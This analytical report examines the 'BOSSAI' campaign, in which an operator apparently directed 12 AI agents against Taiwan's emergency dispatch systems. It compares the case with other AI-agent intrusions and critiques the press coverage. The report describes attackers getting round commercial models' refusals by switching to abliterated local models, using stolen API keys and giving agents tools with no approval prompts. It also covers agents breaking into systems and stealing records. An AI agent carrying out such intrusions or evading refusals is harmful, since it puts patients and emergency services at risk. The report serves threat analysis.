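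The seemingly contradictory accounts of the National Fire Agency could be consistent, because the login portal where the agents guessed passwords is only one way in. According to the Control Yuan, Kaohsiung's fire department built and maintained the "National Fire Agency version" of two apps, one for sending out crews and one for calling 119. Someone who broke into those apps could be said to have entered the national agency's system without having touched its own login portal. The Kaohsiung hacker reached live cases across Taiwan through such software. A similar break-in might explain how the new suspects could have got Taoyuan's data, and why Taoyuan's fire department responded by securing its links to other systems.

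The difference in dates may also matter. Somebody could have got into a national system in April and lost access when a fire department tightened its security. The login guesses that Acronis saw might then have been an attempt to get back in. Without some such explanation, the guesses count slightly against both accounts describing the same people, since an attacker who is already inside has less need to guess passwords.

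The investigators' silence about the other ten countries is easier to understand. They were looking for the source of an undertaker's information, and attacks on targets such as a Thai university were irrelevant to that. Radar Digital, which compared the two accounts on 17 November, pointed out that Acronis's findings do not prove that the three suspects took part in all of the episodes abroad, and that the official statement does not establish what each suspect did. The Bureau could be right about the emergency calls even if only one of the three, or somebody else, attacked the universities.

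### Whether it is the same BOSSAI

The link between the two cases depends heavily on the name BOSSAI. 張 and Radar Digital both reported that the Bureau called the suspects' system by that name. The police account in 報新聞 mentions neither BOSSAI nor AI, and 詹 mentioned AI agents but not BOSSAI. In *駭客竊資售殯葬業者 兩駭客遭羈押*, Epoch Times Taiwan (台灣大紀元, 2026) also attributed the claim about AI agents to the Bureau. Although several outlets carried the story, most of what connects it to Acronis's findings comes from one agency's statement.

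羅欣怡 (2026), in *總是快一步！無照殯葬勾駭客集團 入侵救護系統「即時搶屍」詐財不辦事*, reported for the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN that the hackers called themselves "bossjy", which is modest evidence that the Bureau did not borrow the name BOSSAI from Acronis. A group called "bossjy" might call its AI system BOSSAI. If so, the operator chose the name, and the Bureau could have found it on a suspect's computer. "Boss" is a common word in usernames, so the resemblance could be a coincidence. The evidence would be much better if "bossjy" also appeared in the files that Acronis copied.

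The shared location, Hualien, is stronger evidence than the shared name, because the Bureau is unlikely to have taken a suspect's home address from a press report. Both accounts also describe AI agents, rented servers and an interest in Taiwan's emergency dispatch systems. None of these details is unusual by itself in 2026, but together with the name and the place, they make it very likely that Acronis and the Bureau were describing the same system, or at least the same people's work.

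Acronis and the Taiwanese investigators have not credited each other, and the reports of the Taiwanese case by 張, 詹 and 報新聞 do not mention Acronis. There is no sign that the two inquiries cooperated, so it is more significant that they started from different points and reached the same small part of Taiwan. Acronis's publication may still have led the investigators to act sooner than they had planned, because it could have alerted the suspects.

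### One operator among three suspects

If the accounts concern the same system, the simplest way to reconcile them is to assume that one of the three suspects was the operator Acronis described. The other two could have dealt with undertakers, rented servers or turned the stolen data into a feed that a salesperson could read. Acronis would then be right that one person directed the agents, and the Bureau would be right that three people took part in the crime. This would also explain why Acronis placed the operator in one city while the investigators searched homes in three areas.

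Alternatively, all three may have used the same server and Acronis mistook them for one person. The searches make this less likely. If the suspects lived in different parts of Taiwan, their connections would have come from different places, and the researchers would probably have noticed. The researchers might have missed this if everyone had connected through the same rented machine, which is how the Bureau says the suspects hid their location from their victims. But then Acronis would have had trouble placing anyone in Hualien.

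The group may also have had several servers, of which Acronis found only one. This fits well with the missing Taoyuan data. A service for undertakers has to run around the clock without mistakes, so its owner might keep it off a machine where experimental agents were attacking universities. If there were several servers, Acronis saw only part of the operation, and its finding of a single operator applied only to that part. One suspect could still have been the operator, and the two explanations together account for more of the evidence than either does alone.

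On this view, the term "lone operator" is probably accurate for whoever controlled the agents on Acronis's server but misleading for the business as a whole. This view also weakens the idea that the attacker had no backer, because an undertaker who orders data in advance is a kind of sponsor, though a much smaller one than a government. All of this assumes that the Bureau's allegations are broadly true, which no court has yet decided.

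### What would settle it

The most direct test would be to compare the seized computers with Acronis's files. Many people log in to rented servers with a pair of digital keys, a private one on their own computer and a matching public one on the server. If a suspect's laptop held the private key to the server Acronis analysed, that would link it to BOSSAI far more firmly than a shared name does. Finding such keys on two suspects' laptops would suggest that Acronis had missed someone.

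Investigators could also use the agents' conversations, which contain the operator's orders, presumably with times. If one suspect was on a flight while somebody was pasting reports between agents, that suspect was not the operator at that moment. Payment records from the hosting companies could show who rented the machines, and messages with the undertaker could show who did the selling. The graphics processors would also be useful, because they are bulky and expensive and the operator kept them on the premises. 報新聞 listed desktop computers among the seized items but did not say what was in them.

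Acronis could answer some of the remaining questions by saying whether its files contain data from Taoyuan and whether the operator sorted the Taipei records for cardiac arrests. Evidence of such sorting would connect the Taipei theft to the funeral trade more closely than anything published so far.

An indictment should set out what prosecutors say each suspect did. At best, it would also show where the Bureau got the name BOSSAI. It may not cover the attacks abroad, because prosecutors in Taoyuan can prove the sale of emergency data without them. A court could then convict all three suspects without establishing who attacked the Thai universities.

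## Acronis's category of the AI-augmented threat actor

Acronis used BOSSAI to introduce its own category, the AI-augmented threat actor (AAT). Security companies call anyone who attacks computer systems a threat actor, and an AAT is one who uses AI to extend their reach. Acronis claims that AI lets an attacker go after more targets, and run more of an attack at once, without using better techniques than before. It returned to this point in a broader report on the year's threats. *Acronis says AI is speeding up cyberattacks across cloud* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company sees BOSSAI as a sign that one attacker can now coordinate work that used to need more time or staff.

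The category does not require the operator to have worked alone. If three people ran the business, as Taiwan's Investigation Bureau suspects, AI could still have extended what they could do.

### Between chatbot help and an attack without a person

A chatbot gives an attacker text, such as a fraudulent email or code, which the attacker still has to send or run. An AAT's models also run commands against the target and act on the results. In an attack without a person, the models decide what to do at every stage, from getting in to doing the damage. Writing about ransomware run by an agent, the security company Trend Micro warned that a single decision can now take an attack from entry to damage "with no human action in between".

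BOSSAI falls in the middle, because the agents chose their own steps during a job and the operator decided what happened between jobs. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* that the operator could assign tasks and monitor the agents through the messaging apps WeChat and LINE, and that several tools had no approval prompts. A phone may therefore have been enough to run the system, and agents could choose and use those tools without anyone's confirmation.

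AAT is a label for the attacker, whereas other companies mostly classify attacks. Baciu's analysis for the security company Bitdefender, *3AM Hits European Schools*, uses three classes. In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malicious software. In an AI-assisted attack, people build the tools and use AI to work faster. In an AI-operated attack, a model chooses the commands, reads the results and adjusts. The BOSSAI operator used AI to help build servers and let agents carry out attacks, so the campaign belongs in at least two of these classes, but the operator is an AAT throughout.

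The name was not entirely new. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) has a chapter on "AI-augmented cyber operations". Sophos also has an "AI-augmented" class, but uses the term rather differently, to include malicious software that queries a model for commands while it runs.

### Other cases from 2026

The Israeli security company Dream reported an attack on Taiwanese government systems that ran from 1 to 4 July. Tenable describes 12 waves of attack, which started from a single government portal. AI agents mapped 21 connected systems, took control of 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. Paganini (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, reports that there were eight agents and that the attackers built the system entirely from publicly available agents.

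Cisco Talos found a Chinese-speaking criminal group, which it calls UAT-10147, that breaks into web servers to manipulate search results and steal data. The group used PentestGPT, an open-source platform for AI-run penetration testing, to scan websites and try known attacks on them, and it got into at least one site this way. An AI tool also wrote the group a manual for one type of attack, with examples and a record of a real break-in. People did some of the work by hand, and Cisco Talos called the operation "semi-autonomous".

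In the 3AM case, a ransomware attack on a group of schools in the UK, Baciu inferred the use of AI largely from timing. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, repeated it unchanged after 41 seconds, altered one part 49 seconds later, and rewrote the whole command for a different tool 47 seconds after that. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite than for a small correction. The delay stayed between 40 and 101 seconds over nine retries, while moving to a new task took minutes. Baciu thinks a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries.

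Among the attackers Anthropic has described, the closest match to BOSSAI is a French speaker it calls GTG-50029, who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The attacker used Claude, Anthropic's model, through access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. A framework managed sub-agents that explored targets, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. The attacker got into at least four websites and took about 140,000 records from a campaign management platform, including people's political opinions.

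| Case | People | Who chose the next step | Models | Confirmed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSSAI | One operator, according to Acronis | Agents within a job, the operator between jobs | Mostly abliterated models for attacks | About ten organisations entered or data collected from them |
| Dream's July case | Unknown | Mostly agents, though the human role is disputed | Publicly available agents | 85 accounts taken over, more than 2,564 personnel records copied |
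| UAT-10147 | A group of unknown size | Partly AI tools, partly people | Not named; used through PentestGPT and other tools | Servers affected in five countries |
| 3AM | Unknown | Apparently a person for tasks and a model for retries | Unknown | One group of schools breached, with access to others |
| GTG-50029 | One | The attacker set tasks and sub-agents worked on them | Claude and others | At least four websites entered, about 140,000 records taken |

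BOSSAI, UAT-10147 and GTG-50029 fit the AAT category easily. The 3AM attacker fits if Baciu is right about the division of work, and the July attackers fit if people had a real part in running the attack.

This category is so broad that it does little more than separate these attackers from chatbot users. Anthropic wrote that AI carried out or directed most of the operations in its September report, while people set the targets and reviewed what was stolen. Those operations include both Russian espionage and ordinary extortion. Attributing them all to AATs would be accurate, but it would not help a fire department work out who is attacking it. In a separate framework, Anthropic gives each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100, which at least allows for degrees of risk.

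### Whether the July attack was fully autonomous

SecureWorld described a system that appeared to have planned, carried out and corrected its own attack "with minimal human steering", reportedly the first fully autonomous attack on a government. Liu, in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, reported for CNN that experts believed the same, but also quoted a finding that the attack had involved "a hybrid approach". Al-Monitor (2026) quoted Taiwan's digital ministry as saying that it had fully examined the attack's sources, methods and impact.

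The disagreement may be partly about wording, since minimal steering still involves a person. Somebody must have set up the agents and, presumably, directed them at Taiwan. Paganini reports that the system changed tactics by itself whenever it got stuck, but BOSSAI's agents also had to solve problems by themselves during a job.

The attack came in 12 waves over four days. "Fully autonomous" is a fair description if the agents used the results of one wave to plan and start the next. If a person read the results and launched each new wave, the attack was closer to BOSSAI, but with agents that were better connected to one another.

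Dream may be able to answer this. SecurityBuzz's *AI Agents Autonomously Breached Taiwan Government Networks in Four Days* traces the discovery to a 160-megabyte archive of the agents' logs, and such logs normally include any messages a person sent. A timestamped list of those messages would settle most of the dispute. Until someone publishes one, "largely autonomous" is the safer term.

Researchers have more difficulty telling how an attacker used AI when they don't have the attacker's logs. Baciu could not rule out that the 3AM attacker was copying text by hand between a model and the schools' machines, much as the BOSSAI operator did between agents.

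### Reach and sophistication

BOSSAI's confirmed break-ins support Acronis's claim, because the agents relied on old, well-known weaknesses. The more successful July attack also fits the claim. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told TechRadar that the agents in that attack "invented nothing new to run it with" and that familiar failures had opened every confirmed path. Baciu found nothing new among the 3AM attacker's tools either.

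Anthropic drew nearly the opposite lesson from its own cases, under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In two of them, AI gave the attackers more than reach. GTG-50029 used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had AI agents search security and network products for unknown flaws, and one of its automated processes found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

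Anthropic's evidence is limited because the company chose its most notable cases, which it said were not typical. The undergraduates were also not beginners, since one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Even so, one newly discovered, exploitable flaw is enough to show that AI can help attackers do more than increase the number of their attacks.

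The models may explain much of the difference between the two companies' conclusions. The attackers Anthropic described had Claude, while BOSSAI's attacking agents mostly had weaker, abliterated models. A BOSSAI operator with a stronger and more cooperative model might have found new flaws as well. "Reach rather than sophistication" therefore describes BOSSAI well but is doubtful as a claim about AI in general. Acronis does not seem to hold to it strictly, since IT Brief reported the company's view that the basics of defence remain the same even as the volume and sophistication of attacks rise.

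The claim also depends on whose sophistication is meant, because an attack that is routine for an expert can be far beyond the person who launches it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported that a beginner had breached 14 companies, more organisations than BOSSAI is known to have reached. AI supplied skill to that attacker, whereas Santiago Pontiroli of Acronis told Mitchell that the year's biggest trend was AI helping "capable operators" coordinate more of an attack. It is unclear whether the BOSSAI operator was capable without AI.

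Reach is difficult to measure as well. UAT-10147's target list had about 170,000 web addresses, roughly 350 times as many as the BOSSAI operator's list for Thailand, but a long list takes little effort to compile. A better measure would be what Anthropic calls uplift, the difference between the harm an attacker does with AI and the harm the same attacker would have done without it. Nobody can observe how much harm the BOSSAI operator would have done without AI. The agents very plausibly extended the operator's reach, but by how much is unknown.

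### Whether BOSSAI was novel

Acronis's summary introduced the 12-agent mesh with the word "Novelly". The sentence describes three features that all had precedents: agents with separate roles, work towards a common goal, and the use of open-source penetration-testing platforms.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group's operation, which the company had detected in September 2025, a year before Acronis's investigation. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated. The group with the two undergraduates had a lead agent that divided up work and sent the parts to many sub-agents at once, and BOSSAI had nothing comparable. The same group also ran 13 agents on a schedule just to collect documents, while BOSSAI had 12 agents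 in total.

Attackers had also used open-source platforms before. UAT-10147 used PentestGPT, and Anthropic described a Russian-speaking attacker who used an open-source platform to attack live websites without supervision. In the GTG-50029 case, one person had already run sub-agents against several organisations.

Acronis's more modest claim, that the case gives "an unusually detailed view" of such a system, is better supported. Other researchers had also worked from attackers' own material. Cisco Talos found UAT-10147's files on an open server, and Biasini studied prompt logs from attackers' machines. Straiker's *CARLIY0S* drew on the attackers' own systems to describe how a group used several AI models against Latin American banks. BOSSAI stands out because the operator's orders, the commercial models' refusals, the switch to weaker models, the false findings and the stolen data were all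 in one place.

The BOSSAI files cover both commercial and local models, so they can show what an attacker does after a model refuses a request. Few investigators get evidence that broad. Anthropic normally sees only what attackers do with Claude. Bitdefender studied the 3AM attack from the schools' side and could not tell which model the attacker used.

Acronis's most valuable addition is its record of failures, which covers a wider range than earlier ones. The research group Unit 42 had already described an agent whose own attempts at breaking in all failed, and UAT-10147's AI-written manual records that one way of confirming a break-in did not work.

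Such records are rare partly because researchers often learn about attacks from victims, who usually call for help after a break-in and seldom after a failed attempt, such as when an agent misreads an error page and gives up. Public accounts therefore tend to make attacking agents look more reliable than they are. An attacker's own server keeps records of both failed and successful attempts.

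## How the press reported the findings

Coverage of BOSSAI began with Acronis's findings, and the security press wrote about one attacker and 12 agents. Taiwanese outlets, which started to report the arrests on 16 November, focused on undertakers, and few reports covered both.

Nearly everything the security press printed about the agents goes back to Acronis, sometimes through another outlet. The number of articles therefore shows little about how well anyone has checked the findings, and agreement between them adds little to the evidence.

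### The first week

Cerrudo's article for the trade site eSecurity Planet appeared on 4 November, the same day as Acronis's analysis. No earlier account of BOSSAI is known, so the article almost certainly relied on Acronis. Its cautious headline says only that one hacker used the agents to "target" Taiwan's emergency services, which would be true even if every attack had failed. Neither the headline nor the summary line beneath it mentions the models' refusals or the agents' mistakes.

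The Hacker News published its report five days later, based on Acronis's detailed analysis. Its headline names the theft of Taipei's dispatch records, one of the best-supported findings in the case. Its summary line says that the attacker collected data in three countries, whereas Reyes's and Lagonsin's summary lines give the 11 countries that the operator had targeted. The Hacker News also includes a table of five other emergency-service targets with the result for each, including the attacks that failed.

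The outlet also noticed that Acronis's summary conflicts with the details on whether anyone stole the patient data. It pointed out that Acronis had not said whether anyone had warned the victims. It is unclear whether the outlet asked Acronis about this.

The opening paragraphs of The Hacker News' article leave out Acronis's broader argument that AI extends an attacker's reach. This was sensible, since the argument is harder to check than the facts of the case and serves Acronis's commercial interests. The article also calls the attacker "he", whereas Acronis's summary and introduction use only neutral terms such as "the operator". Acronis's detailed analysis may give a reason for the pronoun, or the writer may have used it out of habit.

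Reyes's article for 0dayNews, published the same day, is a two-minute digest of that report. It opens with the word "Confirmed" but ends with a "moderate" confidence rating for its analysis, because it rests on "one secondary report". The closing assessment is the accurate one. The only source linked for the BOSSAI findings is The Hacker News, although a standing notice at the foot of the page reads "Every factual claim in this article links to a primary source".

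The digest also makes its research look broader than it was. It sets Acronis's summary beside the detailed account of the patient data and says "The two differ", without mentioning that The Hacker News had already made this comparison. A reader could easily mistake this for a second, independent check of Acronis's text. Reyes did add a judgement that the agents were error-prone and succeeded through old techniques, and a separate list of what remained unconfirmed. That list, which few news articles include, made the digest more careful than its first word suggests.

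On 10 November Pogorelec covered BOSSAI for Help Net Security, drawing on a separate, broader Acronis report on the year's threats. The article gives BOSSAI two paragraphs and takes its headline from an unrelated finding about malicious add-ons for AI agents. Those paragraphs contain details missing from most other coverage, including that the operator directed the agents through chat apps. They also describe stored instructions, covering both working methods and facts about targets, that the agents could use again in later campaigns. This let the agents build on earlier work even though they did not communicate with each other, and the operator did not have to explain everything each time.

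Pogorelec wrote that the operator had connected "more than 10 AI models" to attack tools. This may refer loosely to the 12 agents, or Acronis may have counted models separately for its broader report. Pogorelec's two paragraphs leave out the refusals, the manual copying between agents and the false findings, so BOSSAI seems to run more smoothly than it does in Acronis's account.

### How theft became an attempt to paralyse services

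Sun Media published its item in Taiwan at 11:48 a.m. on 16 November. The item summarises a bulletin from Security Affairs, a foreign security news website, and covers about nine subjects in five paragraphs, including stolen user data, computer chips in China and the worries of two well-known figures in AI. Its two sentences on BOSSAI do not mention Acronis, the operator or any stolen records.

According to the first of those sentences, BOSSAI tried to paralyse (癱瘓) critical operations. The accounts of Acronis's findings do not support this. They describe agents that copied records, guessed passwords and scanned for weaknesses, and an attacker who presumably wanted money. The agents might have been able to do damage at the dispatch vendor, but a thief would also have had good reasons to break in there. No outlet that described the attacks in detail reported an attempt to shut anything down.

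If the Investigation Bureau is right that the motive was to sell news of cardiac arrests to undertakers, sabotaging the dispatch system would also have hurt that business by cutting off the supply of new cases.

The error may have started with Security Affairs or with Sun Media. The bulletin may have given little more than the title of Acronis's analysis, which calls BOSSAI an "AI attack mesh that targeted Taiwan's emergency services". Somebody who had only those words would have to guess what the attacker wanted. They could have taken "mesh" to mean the distributed system of coordinated agents that the item describes, and "targeted" to mean an attempt to paralyse the services. This explanation is a guess, but everything the item says about BOSSAI could have come from that title and some guesswork.

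The change matters more in Taiwan than in most places. An attempt to disable ambulances and fire engines sounds like preparation for war, and many Taiwanese readers would suspect China. But the evidence so far points to somebody stealing data to sell.

### Coverage after the arrests

Sun Media, a Taiwanese outlet, presented BOSSAI as foreign technology news on the same day that Taiwan's authorities announced a case against its suspected users. It did not mention the arrests, but it may have published before news of them was available. The public broadcaster's report by 詹 came out at 2:07 p.m., more than two hours after Sun Media's.

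The Taiwanese reports of the case relied mainly on officials. 張 used statements from the Investigation Bureau and Taoyuan's fire department, and illustrated the article with a picture supplied by the Bureau. These reports added details that Acronis could not have found on a server, such as the alleged buyers and the quarrel that brought in the police. They did not mention Acronis, Thailand, Mexico or the theft of Taipei's dispatch records, although the theft had been public knowledge for 12 days. Their readers therefore had no reason to ask whether Taipei's records had also been for sale.

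Readers could take the headline of 詹's report to mean that AI both broke into the fire services' systems and listened in on rescue crews. The police linked the eavesdropping to a dealer who allegedly sold specially tuned radios, which work without AI.

On 17 November, Radar Digital reported the Bureau's allegations alongside Acronis's findings, although much of the site's other material concerns online advertising and search rankings. The article, which also has Portuguese and Spanish versions, warned readers not to assume that the three suspects had carried out every attack abroad. It listed Hualien among the places searched but didn't mention that Acronis's researchers had placed the operator in Hualien City. This match is the best evidence that the two accounts are connected. The article also didn't explain why Acronis described one operator while the Bureau had three suspects.

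Lagonsin's article for IT Brief, a New Zealand site for technology managers, followed on 18 November, about 40 hours after 詹's report. It reported that one person in Taiwan had run the campaign, but did not mention the arrests or that a court had already detained two suspected hackers.

The most likely reason is that Lagonsin worked from material Acronis had prepared earlier. The article quotes only Acronis's research unit as a whole, which said that AI can give an individual "significantly greater reach and operational capacity". Companies often supply such collective quotations in press releases. Another possible reason is that the Taiwanese announcement was in Chinese, though an English account had been online since the day before.

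In other respects this is one of the most informative articles on the case. It names the attack tools and reports the 16 weak points at the lending firm, the flaw in the payment service, the false-positive figure and the Honduran military host. It also has a separate section on the agents' failures. It doesn't mention Hualien or whether anyone warned the victims, and it describes the patient records as both stolen and exposed without noting that these accounts conflict.

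Lagonsin also made the motive sound more settled than Acronis had. Acronis wrote that it was unclear whether the attacker had "any specific affiliation", but Lagonsin reported this as a finding of "no clear political or ideological motive". Someone paid to attack Taiwan for a government has an affiliation but may have no ideology, so Lagonsin's wording drops Acronis's open question of whether the attacker had a sponsor.

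### Four claims compared

The table compares how each account described the emergency data, the number of attackers, the agents' independence and the refusals. The entry for Cerrudo covers the headline and summary line.

| Account | Emergency data | Attackers | Agents' independence | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronis, summary | Theft of medical and personal data | A single operator | "Excessive autonomy" | Resistance to every prompt aimed at finding or exploiting weaknesses |
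| Cerrudo | BOSSAI "exposed" records | One hacker | One hacker used the agents | No mention |
| The Hacker News | Theft of dispatch records, exposure of patient data | One person, with high confidence | Attacker pasted output between agents | Models mostly refused to help with attacks |
| Reyes | As in The Hacker News | One person, "Confirmed" | As in The Hacker News | Models "mostly refused to help" |
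| Pogorelec | "Activity involving emergency services" | One operator | Several tools ran without approval | No mention |
| Sun Media | An attempt to paralyse services | No mention | Agents able to fight in coordination | No mention |
| Radar Digital | Theft of emergency call records | One operator and three suspects | Operator transferred results by hand | Models repeatedly refused |
| Lagonsin | Theft of dispatch data, conflicting accounts of patient records | One person | Operator moved output by hand | Models refused in several cases |

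The word "exposed" is misleading in two of the summary lines. In Cerrudo's, BOSSAI exposed emergency records, and in Lagonsin's, the campaign exposed patient records. Taipei's patient platform was already open, so this wording shifts responsibility from whoever left it open to the attacker who noticed. If Cerrudo's line refers to the dispatch records instead, "exposed" is too weak, because the agents copied them.

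The press accounts differ most on how independently the agents worked. Reyes and Lagonsin both explain that the operator moved text between agents by hand, but neither reports that the operator had told the agents not to ask questions. Their readers would probably picture a person closely supervising the work. Pogorelec reports that the agents could use several tools without approval, but not that they needed a person to pass on their results. Both the agents' freedom to act and their reliance on the operator are real, and readers need to know about both to understand how BOSSAI worked.

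The Hacker News wrote that commercial models "mostly refused to help him attack". Reyes shortened this to "mostly refused to help". Commercial models had helped to build BOSSAI, but someone who read only the shorter version could conclude that they had played almost no part in it.
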